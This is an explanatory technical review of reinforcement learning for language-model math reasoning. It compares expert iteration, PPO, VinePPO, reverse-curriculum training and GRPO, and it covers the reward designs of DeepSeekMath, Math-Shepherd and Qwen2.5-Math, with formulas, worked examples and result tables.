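Some of the other evidence is weaker because the text and table in Havrilla and colleagues' paper disagree. They write that most models of the same size have pass@96 scores within 3 percent of the best one, but in their table this is true of only three of the eight models at each size, counting the best. They also write that, without a warm start, the prompted 13B model has a pass@96 of 83 percent on GSM8K, which would mean that training added nothing to the range of problems it could solve. In their table, that model scores 27 percent before training and 83 percent after. If the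 table is right, training greatly widened the range, although the prompted model may have failed in part because it had not learned the expected format.

A small search budget could also explain some of the results. PPO stopped improving about a quarter of the way through its run, so more steps with the same settings would probably not have helped. Expert iteration, with 24 times as many attempts per question in each round and a higher temperature, levelled off as well, so sampling more in the same way is unlikely to have led to much better results. But expert iteration's scores with four and 96 samples differed by a few points, about as much as its lead over PPO after a warm start. Havrilla and colleagues did not report a PPO run that combined many rollouts per question with a high temperature and a weak KL penalty.

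GSM8K is also easy enough to leave few new solutions to discover. A fine-tuned 7B model solves most of the test problems at least once in 96 attempts, and can presumably do the same on the training problems. These runs explored little, but the experiments don't show whether the models, the settings or the problems were responsible.

### VinePPO and the value model

PPO's main advantage over filtering should be that it can give different steps different credit, but this works only if its value model can identify which steps help. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested whether it can. They fine-tuned two models with extensive mathematical pretraining, DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, on GSM8K or MATH, and then trained them with PPO, using a reward based only on checking the final answer.

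Kazemnejad and colleagues found the true value of an intermediate step by having the policy continue from it 256 times and counting how often it reached the right answer. PPO's value model looked well trained by a standard measure, since its estimates explained 70 to 90 percent of the variance. But when given five possible next steps, it rated the best one highest little more often than chance for most of the training. Both results are possible because a value model can explain much of the variance by recognising which questions are easy. Its errors also grew towards the end of a solution. The researchers suspect that it had memorised typical openings and could not handle the more varied steps that followed.

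Their method, VinePPO, replaces the value model with sampling. At each intermediate step, the current policy writes *K* new continuations, usually nine, and the share that ends correctly serves as the value:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k \qquad\qquad \hat A = \hat V(s_{\text{after}}) - \hat V(s_{\text{before}})$$

The advantage of a step is thus the change it makes to the chance of success, and all tokens in the step receive the same advantage. In one example, the model has to find the lowest or highest point of the parabola *y* = −3*x*² − 30*x* − 81. The first step factors out −3 and has an advantage of 0. The second proposes completing the square by adding 25, which has an advantage of 0.2, and the third does this correctly, which has an advantage of 0.5. The five remaining steps all have an advantage of 0 because the model's chance of success no longer changes. Plain expert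 iteration would imitate all eight steps equally.

Every method in the comparison trained on 64 rollouts per question. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both datasets, and its lead over PPO was larger on MATH than on GSM8K. On MATH, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy (42.8 percent for DeepSeekMath) in 2.8 times fewer gradient steps with DeepSeekMath and nine times fewer with RhoMath. The 64 rollouts do not include VinePPO's continuations, so it sampled far more text than the other methods. The continuations also slowed each step, which took 583 seconds instead of 312 for DeepSeekMath. VinePPO still matched PPO in about two thirds of the time with DeepSeekMath, the larger model, and one third with RhoMath.

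Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a version of expert iteration that sampled eight solutions per question in each round. It overfitted the training questions, and sampling 32 solutions did not significantly improve it. For a given accuracy on the training questions, VinePPO had the highest accuracy on the test questions. This suggests that PPO performed no better than filtering in 2024 partly because its value model gave poor guidance. Havrilla and colleagues did not discuss this possibility, but they had noticed that the value model's gradients interfered with the policy, and they had to separate the two to keep training stable.

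Poor credit assignment may also have limited exploration. At a temperature of 1.0, Kazemnejad and colleagues' PPO run diverged, while VinePPO learned faster than it did at lower temperatures. They think the value model could not handle more varied solutions. If so, the same weakness partly explains why Havrilla and colleagues had to use low temperatures with PPO. Kazemnejad and colleagues also tried several values of β, the KL penalty, and chose the smallest, 0.0001, which is 500 times weaker than the 0.05 Havrilla and colleagues used. VinePPO's models and main dataset also differed, so the results do not show how much Llama 2 would have gained on GSM8K.

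### Starting partway through a solution

An earlier attempt to improve PPO changed where rollouts begin. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, February 2024) proposed giving the model most of a correct solution and having it write only the end. Once the model can do that, training moves the starting point back towards the question.

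The motivation for starting partway through a solution is that errors accumulate. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each right 60 percent of the time, it completes all five correctly in about 8 percent of attempts. If it starts after the fourth step, it succeeds in 60 percent. Failures also become more informative. If the model usually succeeds when it starts after the third step but fails when it starts after the second, the problem probably lies in the third step. Checking final answers can therefore help locate errors without a reward for individual steps.

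Xi and colleagues took five or six starting points from each worked solution. In their first version, training moved through these in order, but accuracy dropped whenever it went on to a harder stage. Their final method, R³, mixes all the starting points from the beginning. After a warm start, the 7B Llama 2 model had these accuracies on GSM8K with solutions in prose:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
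| SFT | 41.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.7 |
| Starting points in order | 47.7 |
| Starting points mixed (R³) | 50.5 |

When the models wrote programs, R³ beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 5.8 points with Llama 2, 3.5 with CodeLLAMA and 3.2 with Galactica. The reinforcement learning baseline in the table gained 3 points over SFT, almost exactly what Havrilla and colleagues found for PPO with a Llama 2 model of the same size. Their modest result was therefore not unique to their setup.

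R³'s advantage depended on its settings. On GSM8K, the reward included partial credit of 0.2 for a wrong answer that was still a number. Without this partial credit, R³ scored 44.6 percent, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning with it. Raising the KL penalty's weight, β, from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered R³'s score to 44.1 percent. Removing the penalty left the score at 46.6 percent, so R³ did not collapse as ReFT had. Xi and colleagues reported the best result from 50 epochs for each reinforcement-learning method, which probably makes all of them look somewhat better than they are.

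Havrilla and colleagues tried a similar idea, but it did no better than ordinary PPO on GSM8K. They first gave the model about 90 percent of a reference solution, then removed one more step each time the model succeeded. A method that picked the questions the model seemed likely to learn most from also did no better than PPO. They blamed limited exploration and thought that harder problems with more steps might give better results. Their step-removal procedure resembles Xi and colleagues' ordered version more than R³, which may explain part of the disagreement.

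R³'s gains, if real, are unlikely to come mainly from overcoming rare rewards. A Llama 2 model of this size already solved about 40 percent of GSM8K test problems on the first attempt after SFT, so ordinary rollouts earned plenty of rewards. The gains more likely come from better information about where solutions go wrong, which would agree with VinePPO.

Dou, Wu and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Improving RL Exploration for LLM Reasoning through Retrospective Replay* that early in training, a model may have the right idea for a hard problem but make a mistake in carrying it out. Because the answer is wrong, training makes the whole solution less likely, including the good idea, and by the time the model is skilled enough to use the idea, it rarely tries it. Their method stores promising partial solutions and returns to them later. With DeepSeekMath 7B, it reached 70.7 percent accuracy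 on GSM8K and 34.3 percent on MATH, compared with 68.8 and 33.3 percent for PPO.

Those gains are small compared with PPO's own gains of 8.1 and 4.6 points over SFT. Either few good ideas were lost in this way or the method did not recover them well. The method relies on PPO's value model to choose which partial solutions to store, and Kazemnejad and colleagues had found that such models judge partial solutions poorly.

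### Later comparisons of filtering and policy gradients

Keeping only correct solutions still looked competitive in 2025. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, an improved version of this method nearly matched GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the basic version scored 25.9 percent, above a simple policy-gradient method that also learned from wrong answers (24.2) but below PPO (26.9) and GRPO (28.4).

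Filtering improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 iterations and fell behind only later. Each iteration used 4,096 rollouts, so 100 iterations used about 410,000, more than Havrilla and colleagues used in their entire PPO run. Short runs may therefore have made filtering look better than longer runs would have. However, the models and datasets were different, and the PPO run had already stopped improving.

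Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found a much larger difference between the methods. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 synthetic problems, either with GRPO or by fine-tuning on correct solutions from the base model. Each problem applies several filters and transformations to a range of integers, and the answer is a result such as a count or a median. Both methods had 19,200 samples. Chaudhry did 27 tuning runs for the fine-tuning method but used a single GRPO recipe adapted from earlier work.

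With training problems of mixed difficulty, greedy accuracy on the test set rose from 67.3 percent to 69.6 with filtering and 78.8 with GRPO. GRPO led by 8.4 points when all the training problems were easy, and by 10.9 when Chaudhry kept only problems that the base model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. In that last setting, three rounds of filtering with fresh samples closed 3.2 points of the gap. Sampling from the current policy therefore explains part of GRPO's lead, although GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times and this version of filtering only three.

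Filtering favours easy problems because they yield the most correct solutions. Only 595 of the 7,961 solutions it kept from the mixed set came from the hardest third of the problems. On hard test problems, the base model scored 29.0 percent, the filtered models between 23.3 and 29.7, and the GRPO models between 40.7 and 58.0. But dropping the problems that the base model always or never solved did not help filtering, so choosing better problems was not enough to close the gap with GRPO.

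GRPO made the model more reliable but did not enlarge the set of problems it could solve at all. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 98.0 percent of the first 100 test problems, and the GRPO models solved 95.7 to 96.7 percent. The base model's score left almost no room for improvement, so this is a weak test of whether GRPO can find new solutions. It does show that two methods can differ by about ten points in greedy accuracy without either widening the range of solvable problems. So even if Havrilla and colleagues were right that exploration was weak, that is not enough to explain why expert iteration kept up with PPO.

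The experiment covers one artificial task and one small model, with three runs per setting, so the size of GRPO's lead may not carry over to ordinary mathematics. *VinePPO* suggests one reason policy gradients might have an advantage there too. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in MATH solutions barely change the chance of success, so filtering spends much of its training on text that makes little difference. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model take the right branch at a few critical points. It also reports a way to correct these choices without reinforcement learning, so better credit assignment may not require a policy gradient.

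## How did GRPO work in DeepSeekMath, and what did it reward?

Researchers at DeepSeek introduced GRPO, the policy-gradient method in Chaudhry's comparison, in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) in February 2024. It drops PPO's value model and compares several responses to the same question instead. In DeepSeekMath, a reward model scored the responses. That model was trained on labels from the answer check, so correct final answers were rewarded only indirectly. Later papers often present GRPO as a method that rewards them directly.

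### From PPO to GRPO

PPO's value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. Shao and colleagues added that it is hard to train on language tasks, because the reward usually arrives at the last token while the value model has to be accurate at every token. Its estimates serve only as a baseline, and a simpler baseline is the average reward over many answers the policy gives to the same question.

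For each question, GRPO samples a group of *G* responses from the policy and gives each one a reward *r*ᵢ. The advantage of response *i* is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Subtracting the group's mean reward gives a response a positive advantage only if its reward is above that mean. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all questions on one scale, whether their rewards are far apart or close together. With an outcome reward, every token in the response receives the same advantage.

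GRPO therefore doesn't credit some steps more than others, as PPO is meant to. This may have done little harm, given how poorly the value models in *VinePPO* ranked competing steps. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO uses less memory than PPO but often needs far more samples per question. It keeps two sets of model weights in memory, the policy and the reference model, while PPO also needs a third for the value model. It needs more samples because each response is measured only against its group.

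### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the babysitting problem, an answer check scores them, and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Some software divides by *G* − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5. Shao and colleagues do not specify which they used.)

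If a share *p* of the group is correct, the advantages are √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for correct responses and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for wrong ones. The rarer outcome always carries more weight per response, and the effect is strong in groups of 64, the size that DeepSeekMath used:

| Correct responses out of 64 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
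| 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 63 | +0.13 | −7.94 |

When a group's responses are all correct or all wrong, their advantages are zero, but sampling them takes as much compute as sampling any other group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains with a later variant of GRPO that discards such groups.

A reward model behaves differently because its scores almost never tie. Suppose it scores four correct responses at 0.98, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.90 (numbers invented for illustration). The mean is 0.95, the standard deviation is 0.031, and the advantages are about +0.97, 0, +0.65 and −1.62. Training would push down the last response nearly three times as hard as a wrong answer in the first example, although its answer is right. This is useful if the lower score reflects muddled reasoning, but if the difference is noise, dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it.

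### The full objective

GRPO puts these advantages into an objective that otherwise looks much like PPO's:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_{i,t},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_{i,t}\big)-\beta\, D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

Here *T*ᵢ is the length of the *i*-th response in tokens, ρ is the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response, and *D* is the KL penalty for that token.

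The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which is PPO's limit on updates. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms allows the update to correct a probability that has moved the wrong way. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage has dropped to half its old probability. The clipped term is a constant 0.8 times the advantage, so on its own it would do nothing to raise the probability again. The unclipped term is smaller, at 0.5 times the advantage, so the minimum selects it and the update can raise the probability. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced this method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

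The factor 1/*T*ᵢ averages over the tokens of each response, so a token in a 100-token response counts four times as much as one in a 400-token response with the same advantage. Later researchers criticized this choice.

ReFT and most PPO runs subtract the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO makes it a separate term in the objective, which keeps it out of the comparison within the group. The penalty for each token is

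$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.25, *D* is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19. If the two probabilities are swapped, *D* is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31. A plain log ratio would give +0.69 and −0.69 in these two cases. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), both formulas equal the true divergence on average, but only the one in GRPO is never negative for a single token.

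Shao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, which is true of its value. Its gradient is another matter. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that placing this formula in the objective, as GRPO does, gives a biased estimate of the gradient of the divergence. The practical effect is visible in the weight that each token receives when the policy makes one update per batch:

$$\hat A_{i,t} + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

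With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, the KL penalty adds 0.04 to the gradient weight of a token twice as likely under the reference model as under the policy, which is small next to an advantage of 1.73. A token far more likely under the policy loses at most 0.04. But a token 100 times less likely under the policy than under the reference model gains 3.96, which outweighs most advantages, though such tokens seldom appear in samples from the policy itself. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes noisy updates and unstable training to these unbounded weights, and corrects the estimator by multiplying in the ratio ρ.

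### What DeepSeekMath rewarded

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) shows how the usual account of GRPO arises. It credits the algorithm to DeepSeekMath and, in the same passage, defines the reward as 1 for an answer equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, describes GRPO as replacing the value model with rewards for accuracy and format. This confuses the baseline with the reward. GRPO replaces the value model with the group's average reward, and that reward can be of any kind.

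Shao and colleagues present their choices in a comparison of six training methods. They describe each method by where its responses come from and what weight it gives each token. A weight of 1 means plain imitation, and a negative weight makes the token less likely.

| Method | Source of responses | Reward | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Given solutions | None | 1 |
| Offline rejection sampling | SFT model | Answer check | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
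| DPO | SFT model, in pairs | Answer check | Positive for the better response, negative for the worse |
| Online rejection sampling | Current policy | Answer check | 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0 |
| PPO | Current policy | Reward model | Advantage from the value model |
| GRPO | Current policy | Reward model | Advantage within the group, plus the KL term |

In this table, only rejection sampling and DPO use the answer check alone. The table records what Shao and colleagues did, but the algorithms do not require this division. ReFT had combined PPO with an answer check a month earlier, and GRPO can use one just as easily.

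*DeepSeekMath* barely explains why it trained a reward model when the answers were already known. It says only that comparing responses within a group suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same question. This doesn't fit its own reward model well if the training copied *Math-Shepherd*, the earlier work that *DeepSeekMath* followed, where reward models learn from right-or-wrong labels on one solution at a time.

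Four months later, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) gave a fuller reason for using a reward model, but for programming. A compiler can report whether a program passes its tests, but some problems have too few tests to catch every error, so the raw result is noisy. On DeepSeek's internal sets of LeetCode problems, a reward model trained on compiler results clearly beat the raw results as a training signal. Mathematics doesn't have this coverage problem, because checking a final answer almost always shows correctly whether it is right, but the check doesn't test the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had found that a reward model trained on answer labels partly makes up for this. Their finding is the best argument for DeepSeekMath's choice, though Shao and colleagues do not make it.

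### Labels from Math-Shepherd

Shao and colleagues say they built the reward model's training set by following *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier DeepSeek collaboration. That paper describes how to produce labels for both kinds of reward model without human annotators.

The answer check supplies the labels for training an outcome reward model, as it did for Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. Some solutions reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and are wrongly labeled correct, but Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that outcome reward models still work well.

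A process reward model needs a label for every step, but an answer check applies only to final answers. Wang and colleagues therefore define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A second model, the completer, takes the solution up to that step and writes *N* different endings, and the answer check marks each one. Hard estimation labels the step good if at least one ending is correct, while soft estimation uses the share of correct endings as the label.

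Suppose a solution to the babysitting problem converts 50 minutes into 5/6 of an hour, and six of eight endings reach the correct answer of 10 dollars. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75. Suppose another solution treats 50 minutes as half an hour, and one of eight endings happens to correct the error and reach 10 dollars. The hard label is still 1, but the soft label is 0.125.

This is a weakness of hard estimation, and more endings make it worse. If the completer recovers from a bad step 10 percent of the time, the step gets a good label with probability 34 percent when *N* is 4 and 57 percent when *N* is 8. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as completer, hard estimation matched their labels 86 percent of the time at *N* = 4 and less often at higher values, while soft labels got closer to the human ones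 as *N* grew. Reward models trained on the two kinds of label still performed about equally well, and they chose hard labels because those fit into ordinary language-model training.

For the main dataset, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, removed duplicates, and had a 7-billion-parameter completer write eight endings from each step. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They measured the chance of success from each step once, with a fixed completer, and trained a network to predict the result. VinePPO later re-estimated this chance throughout training.

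A reward model can misjudge solutions that an answer check would grade correctly. On an arithmetic sequence problem from a Hungarian school-leaving exam, the outcome reward model gave 0.73 to a solution with the correct answer, −18, and 0.84 to one that makes an error in its second step and ends with −8. The process reward model did better, scoring the faulty step at 0.53 and later steps that depended on it at 0.38.

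Wang and colleagues also used both reward models for reinforcement learning. They began with models fine-tuned on MetaMath, an expanded version of the GSM8K and MATH training data, and measured accuracy with greedy decoding, in percent.

| Training | Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | Llama 2 7B, MATH | Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Mistral 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 66.6 | 19.2 | 77.9 | 28.6 |
| SFT, then rejection sampling | 68.5 | 19.9 | 79.0 | 29.9 |
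| SFT, then PPO with outcome reward model | 70.8 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 31.3 |
| SFT, then PPO with process reward model | 73.2 | 21.6 | 84.1 | 33.0 |

With PPO, step rewards added 0.8 to 2.4 points beyond the gain from outcome rewards. Three months later, Havrilla and colleagues found no such advantage. Their Llama 2 models reached the same accuracy on GSM8K whether the learned rewards scored steps or whole solutions. Neither table shows whether a learned outcome reward beats a simple answer check on MATH, because Wang and colleagues did not run PPO with only the answer check, and Havrilla and colleagues did not train on MATH.

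### Step rewards in GRPO

GRPO computes the advantage differently when each step of a response receives a reward. Shao and colleagues take the scores of all steps in all responses to a question, then normalize each score by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end of the response.

If a three-step response has normalized scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −1.0 because the last step contains a mistake, tokens in the last step get an advantage of −1.0. Those in the second get 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and those in the first get 0. The step with the mistake is penalized most, whereas an outcome reward would penalize all three equally. Because a step's advantage is the sum of its own score and all later scores, it also depends on the number of steps. If every step scores +0.5, the first step's advantage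 is 1.5 in a three-step solution and 5 in a ten-step one.

Sullivan and Koller's *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent, under mild assumptions, to training with a process reward estimated from the group's own samples. Responses with the same opening help show why. If the correct response in the first example and one of the wrong ones open with the same sentence, that sentence receives both +1.73 and −0.58, for a net +1.15 when the responses are equally long. A sentence that opens two wrong responses receives −1.16. Shared openings thus earn credit according to how often they lead to the right answer, much as they do in *Math-Shepherd*. The similarity ends where the responses diverge, because every later token in a response receives the same credit. The paper also finds that when the implied steps are unbalanced, GRPO's objective can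 hinder both exploration and the use of what the policy has already learned.

### The 7B run and its scores

Reinforcement learning was the last of three stages. Shao and colleagues first took a 7-billion-parameter code model and continued its pretraining on 500 billion tokens, more than half of them from mathematical web pages. This base model solved 64.2 percent of GSM8K and 36.2 percent of MATH with a few worked examples in its prompt. They then fine-tuned it on 776,000 examples in English and Chinese, with solutions written as prose, programs or a mix of the two. GRPO started from this instruction-tuned model.

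| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Questions | About 144,000, related to GSM8K and MATH |
| Responses per question | 64 |
| Maximum length | 1,024 tokens |
| KL coefficient β | 0.04 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 |
| Batch size | 1,024 |
| Updates per batch | 1 |

All the questions came from the fine-tuning data, so the policy had already been trained on solutions to them. The original GSM8K and MATH training sets together contain about 15,000 questions, so most of the 144,000 questions must be variants, repeats or similar problems from elsewhere.

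One pass over the questions, with 64 responses to each, produces 9.2 million responses, about four times the likely total for ReFT's whole run. DeepSeekMath does not state how many passes the training made, or whether the batch size counts responses or questions. If it counts responses, each update used 16 questions and a pass took 9,000 updates. If it counts questions, each update used 65,536 responses and a pass took about 140 updates.

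Because there is only one update per batch, the policy being updated is the same one that wrote the responses, so the ratio ρ is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect. Shao and colleagues make the same simplification in the appendix where they derive the gradients. In this run, GRPO was therefore an ordinary policy gradient with rewards normalized within groups and a KL term.

The table shows accuracy in percent when the models reason in prose without tools. MGSM-zh is a set of GSM8K problems in Chinese, and CMATH comes from Chinese elementary-school tests.

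| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.2 | 5.3 |
| MATH | 46.8 | 51.7 | 4.9 |
| MGSM-zh | 73.2 | 79.6 | 6.4 |
| CMATH | 84.6 | 88.8 | 4.2 |

DeepSeekMath was the first open model to score above 50 percent on MATH without tools or voting, close to the 52.9 percent that Shao and colleagues cite for GPT-4. Most of its lead over other open models existed before reinforcement learning. Its instruction-tuned version already scored 9 points higher than the best other open model in their comparison, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2-Math, which scored 37.7 percent.

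Shao and colleagues classify the Chinese benchmarks as out-of-domain because the reinforcement-learning questions were in English. The gains on these benchmarks suggest that the model learned more than the wording of its training questions. But the problems are of the same elementary kind as GSM8K's, and the model had seen Chinese school problems during fine-tuning, so the transfer is between languages more than between kinds of mathematics. GRPO also raised accuracy when the models could write and run programs as they reasoned, from 72.0 to 78.4 percent on MGSM-zh and from 84.3 to 87.6 percent on CMATH, although it had trained only on solutions in prose.

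*DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO with outcome rewards and with process rewards, but neither its account of the training nor its appendix states which produced the released 7B model. Its reference to *Math-Shepherd* suggests process rewards, since step labels are that paper's main contribution, but *Math-Shepherd* also covers outcome labels. The scores above are therefore results for GRPO with some learned reward and can't be attributed to rewarding final answers alone.

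### Four methods on a smaller model

To find out which parts of the training mattered, Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the instruction-tuned model in four ways and tracked its accuracy on two benchmarks. GRPO with process rewards did best, followed by GRPO with outcome rewards, online rejection sampling, and offline rejection sampling.

Offline and online rejection sampling performed similarly early in training and diverged later. Shao and colleagues explain that the policy at first closely resembles the SFT model, so the samples hardly differ, and that fresh samples become more valuable as the policy moves away. Luong and colleagues had seen almost no difference between offline and online self-training on GSM8K, possibly because their online version also kept training on the original solutions, which would keep the policy near its starting point.

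Shao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lead over online rejection sampling to how it weights responses. Rejection sampling reinforces all correct responses equally and ignores wrong ones, while GRPO can reward some responses more than others and penalize bad ones. The experiment cannot isolate this effect, because online rejection sampling used the answer check and GRPO used the reward model. If the 1.3B run used the same 7B reward model as the main run, GRPO also had guidance from a model about five times the size of the policy.

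The comparison does not include a run of GRPO with only the answer check, which would have separated the two effects. It also has no PPO run, so the paper's case for GRPO over PPO is that it uses less memory and computation.

The comparison between the two GRPO versions is cleaner because both use a learned reward. It supports the finding in *Math-Shepherd* that scoring individual steps helps, at least with a small policy model.

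### Refreshing the reward model

A fixed reward model can become less useful as the policy it trains improves. Wang and colleagues had seen signs of this after their PPO runs. They generated 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems with the Mistral model, then chose one either by majority vote or with the process reward model. The reward model's choices were more accurate than majority voting before reinforcement learning (37.3 percent against 35.1) but less accurate afterwards (41.1 against 42.3). On GSM8K, the reward model remained slightly more accurate than voting. Wang and colleagues suspected that the original reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved policy.

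DeepSeekMath addresses this problem with iterative GRPO. After each round of training, the current policy generates new solutions, and the reward model continues training on them, with 10 percent older data mixed in so that it retains what it learned earlier. The current policy also becomes the reference model for the KL penalty in the next round.

Shao and colleagues ran two rounds with the 7B model and report a significant improvement, most of it in the first. They don't say which part of the procedure caused it. The better reward model may have helped, but the new reference model may have helped too, because each reset cancels the accumulated KL penalty and lets the policy move further from where it began. Testing either change alone would have separated their effects.

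### Proposals for more effective training

Shao and colleagues thought their run had explored too little. They had used only questions from the fine-tuning stage and had drawn responses by plain nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most likely next tokens. They suspected this was why training had improved majority voting without raising pass@k. They proposed adding questions from outside the fine-tuning data and using better ways to search for solutions, such as tree search, which explores several continuations at each step. They also stressed faster text generation, since slow sampling limits how much a policy can explore.

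All the methods that Shao and colleagues compared treat the reward as correct, but the team doubted that it is fully reliable on very complex tasks. They noted that even PRM800K, a set of step labels from trained human annotators, has errors in about 20 percent of its annotations. They therefore also called for algorithms that can learn from unreliable rewards, and for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty.

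DeepSeekMath also calls for reward models that generalize to unfamiliar questions and to solutions found by more advanced search, warning that reinforcement learning might otherwise only stabilize what the policy already does. Exploration increases the need for this generalization, because a policy that explores more will write solutions unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are least trustworthy.

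The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, published in December 2024, keeps GRPO but uses fixed rules to score mathematics problems with definite answers, on the grounds that such rules resist manipulation.

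## Why did Qwen2.5-Math combine an answer check with a reward model?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* that they combined an answer check with a reward model because they wanted a training signal that went beyond the final answer. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, seven months after DeepSeekMath, and also used GRPO. The answer check determined whether a response's reward was positive or negative, and the reward model determined its size. The team did not publish a run with the answer check alone, so we can't tell from their results whether the reward model helped. In October, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* and found that adding a reward model for whole solutions did not improve results over the answer check alone.

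### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the reward model

The Qwen team used an earlier model, Qwen2-Math, to help build Qwen2.5-Math. Both come in sizes of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The team had trained Qwen2-Math on about 700 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, code, encyclopedias, exam questions and synthetic problems. It then used the finished 72B model to generate more problems and solutions, and added more web material, especially in Chinese, bringing the corpus to over 1 trillion tokens. After training on this corpus, the 7B Qwen2.5-Math base model solved 55.4 percent of MATH with four worked examples in its prompt, compared with 36.2 percent for DeepSeekMath's base model.

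For supervised fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues collected 580,000 English and 500,000 Chinese problems. For problems with known answers, they generated several solutions with their best current model and kept the correct ones with the highest reward-model scores. For the rest, they chose the most plausible answer by weighted majority vote. Repeating this produced 2 million English and 500,000 Chinese solutions. They also trained the models on a separate dataset to use a Python interpreter. This procedure is expert iteration with a reward model added, so the policy had already learned from many answer-checked solutions before reinforcement learning began.

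The reward model learned from 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, with six responses to each. The answer check labelled every response as correct or wrong, and Yang and colleagues dropped problems whose six responses were all correct or all wrong. They started from the SFT model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with two layers that output a single score, *r*ₘ. If *k* of the six responses are correct, the training loss for the problem is

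$$L = -\frac{1}{k(6-k)}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r_m(\text{correct}) - r_m(\text{wrong})\big)$$

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sum covers every pair of one correct and one wrong response, which makes eight pairs when two of the six are correct. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the correct response scores 2 points higher than the wrong one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

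The loss never compares two correct responses with each other. This matters because of how the combined reward uses the scores.

### The combined reward

If *r*ᵥ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for a response is

$$r = \sigma(0.5\, r_m) + (r_v - 1)$$

The table shows the result for reward-model scores of +2 and −2.

| Final answer | Score *r*ₘ | σ(0.5 *r*ₘ) | *r*ᵥ − 1 | Reward |
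|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Correct | −2 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wrong | +2 | 0.73 | −1 | −0.27 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0.27 | −1 | −0.73 |

Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the reward for a correct answer lies between 0 and 1, and the reward for a wrong one between −1 and 0. A correct response therefore always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, even if the reward model scores the wrong one much higher. The margin can be small, though. A correct response with a score of −8 gets 0.018, and a wrong one with a score of +8 gets −0.018.

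If the four responses in the table formed a GRPO group, their advantages would be +1.33, +0.49, −0.49 and −1.33. The answer check alone would give both correct responses an advantage of +1 and both wrong ones −1. In a group with both correct and wrong responses, adding the reward model shifts weight towards the correct response it scores highest and the wrong one it scores lowest.

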